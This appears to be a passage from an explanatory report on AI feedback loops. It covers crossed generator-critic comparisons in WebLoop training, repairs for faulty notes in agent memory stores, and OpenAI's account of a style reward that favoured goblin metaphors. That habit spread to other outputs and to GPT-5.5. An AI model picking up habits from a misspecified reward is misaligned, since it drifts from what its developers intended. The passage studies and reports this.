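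Six of the 16 points appear only when the generator and critic are both new. For example, the new generator might cite press releases more often, while only the new critic flags them. Restoring the old critic would lower the rate to 12%, and restoring the old generator would lower it to 18%. These rates don't show which critic is right, so people should check a sample of the reports on which the critics disagree.

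If the operator is only studying first drafts, each generator can write its drafts once and both critics can judge them. To study the whole loop, the operator has to run each generator-critic pair from start to finish, because the critic's comments change the later drafts. Testing each pair with both the old and new versions of the note store raises the number of combinations from four to eight.

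*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies such pairings to WebLoop, a system that trains critic and generator jointly. One model writes, criticises and revises web pages, and automated browser tests score the pages before and after revision. For each task, the model writes three pages, and WebLoop selects the middle-scoring page among those that work but are imperfect. The model then writes three critiques of that page and three revisions for each critique.

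The critic never sees the test results. For the first 15 training updates, its reward depends only on how well it identifies which requirements the page meets. After that, the main part of the reward is the improvement that follows critique c:

H(c) = average score of the revisions after c − score of the draft

H alone would also include repairs that the model would have made without the critique. But training compares the three critiques of the same draft, so any improvement common to all three cancels out.

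Joint training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on WebRise, a test of working web pages, from 30.2 to 41.5. The first drafts alone scored 39.1, so most of the gain came before any critique. A version that learned to revise without a critic scored 40.0, so the critic accounts for 1.5 points. On a second benchmark, WebGen-Bench, the same comparison shows a difference of 12.2 points (38.9% with the critic, 26.7% without). The critic's share of a gain can therefore vary greatly with the test.

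In the crossed replay, Meng and colleagues saved the model after 20, 30 and 45 training steps and paired each version as generator with each version as critic. The revised pages improved with later versions in either role, regardless of which version filled the other. The score rose from 38.4 with both roles at step 20 to 41.5 with both at step 45. The reviser always came from the same step as the generator, so the gain from later generators includes better revising.

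These pairings compare finished versions, so they can't show which feedback produced the improvement. In WebLoop, all the roles share one set of weights, so a reward for a good critique can also change how the model writes pages. Tracing a change to one kind of feedback would require retraining the model without it, as in the version without a critic.

### What a rollback can undo

Once an operator has found the harmful note, deleting it stops models from reading it when they process later requests. Deletion doesn't correct reports already delivered, or other notes that a model wrote based on the deleted one. Restoring an earlier copy of the store removes those later notes, but it also removes every useful note added since the copy was made. If thresholds and account flags are kept outside the store, the operator has to restore or review them separately.

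Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a more selective repair. Their system records which notes, tool results and earlier claims each step used. Given a faulty note, it follows these links forward, keeps any step that also has independent support, and reruns the affected steps that the final answer depends on. The researchers compared it with simpler repairs on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, using GPT-4o. They measured how often the repaired answer was correct, and how often a repaired case failed again when they asked the same question using the repaired store.

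| Repair | Correct after repair | Failed again | Sound notes kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every note the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Let a model judge plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow the links and rerun affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow the links and rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

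The selective repair corrected the most answers, but more than a quarter of them failed again. Most of these failures involved outdated notes that the agent should have deleted or updated earlier. Rerunning nearly everything made the repairs last, but took about four times the resources.

All the repairs started with the faulty notes already identified, so the results don't measure how well anyone can find them. The test also gives little evidence about cleaning up notes derived from a bad one. Of 143 candidates, the system judged that 141 still had trusted support, and it removed none. That check is lenient, because one unaffected source is enough even if it supports only part of the content. Wang and colleagues also point out that a rollback can't reverse actions outside the system. For example, a pipeline that has emailed a faulty report can only send a correction.

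Feedback that has entered a model's weights is harder to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of all other responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned them.

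This reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that personality. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred, and noted that training on a model's outputs can reinforce such a habit. Restoring an older model would therefore not be enough if it were then trained on the same data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention them. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users turn the instruction off.
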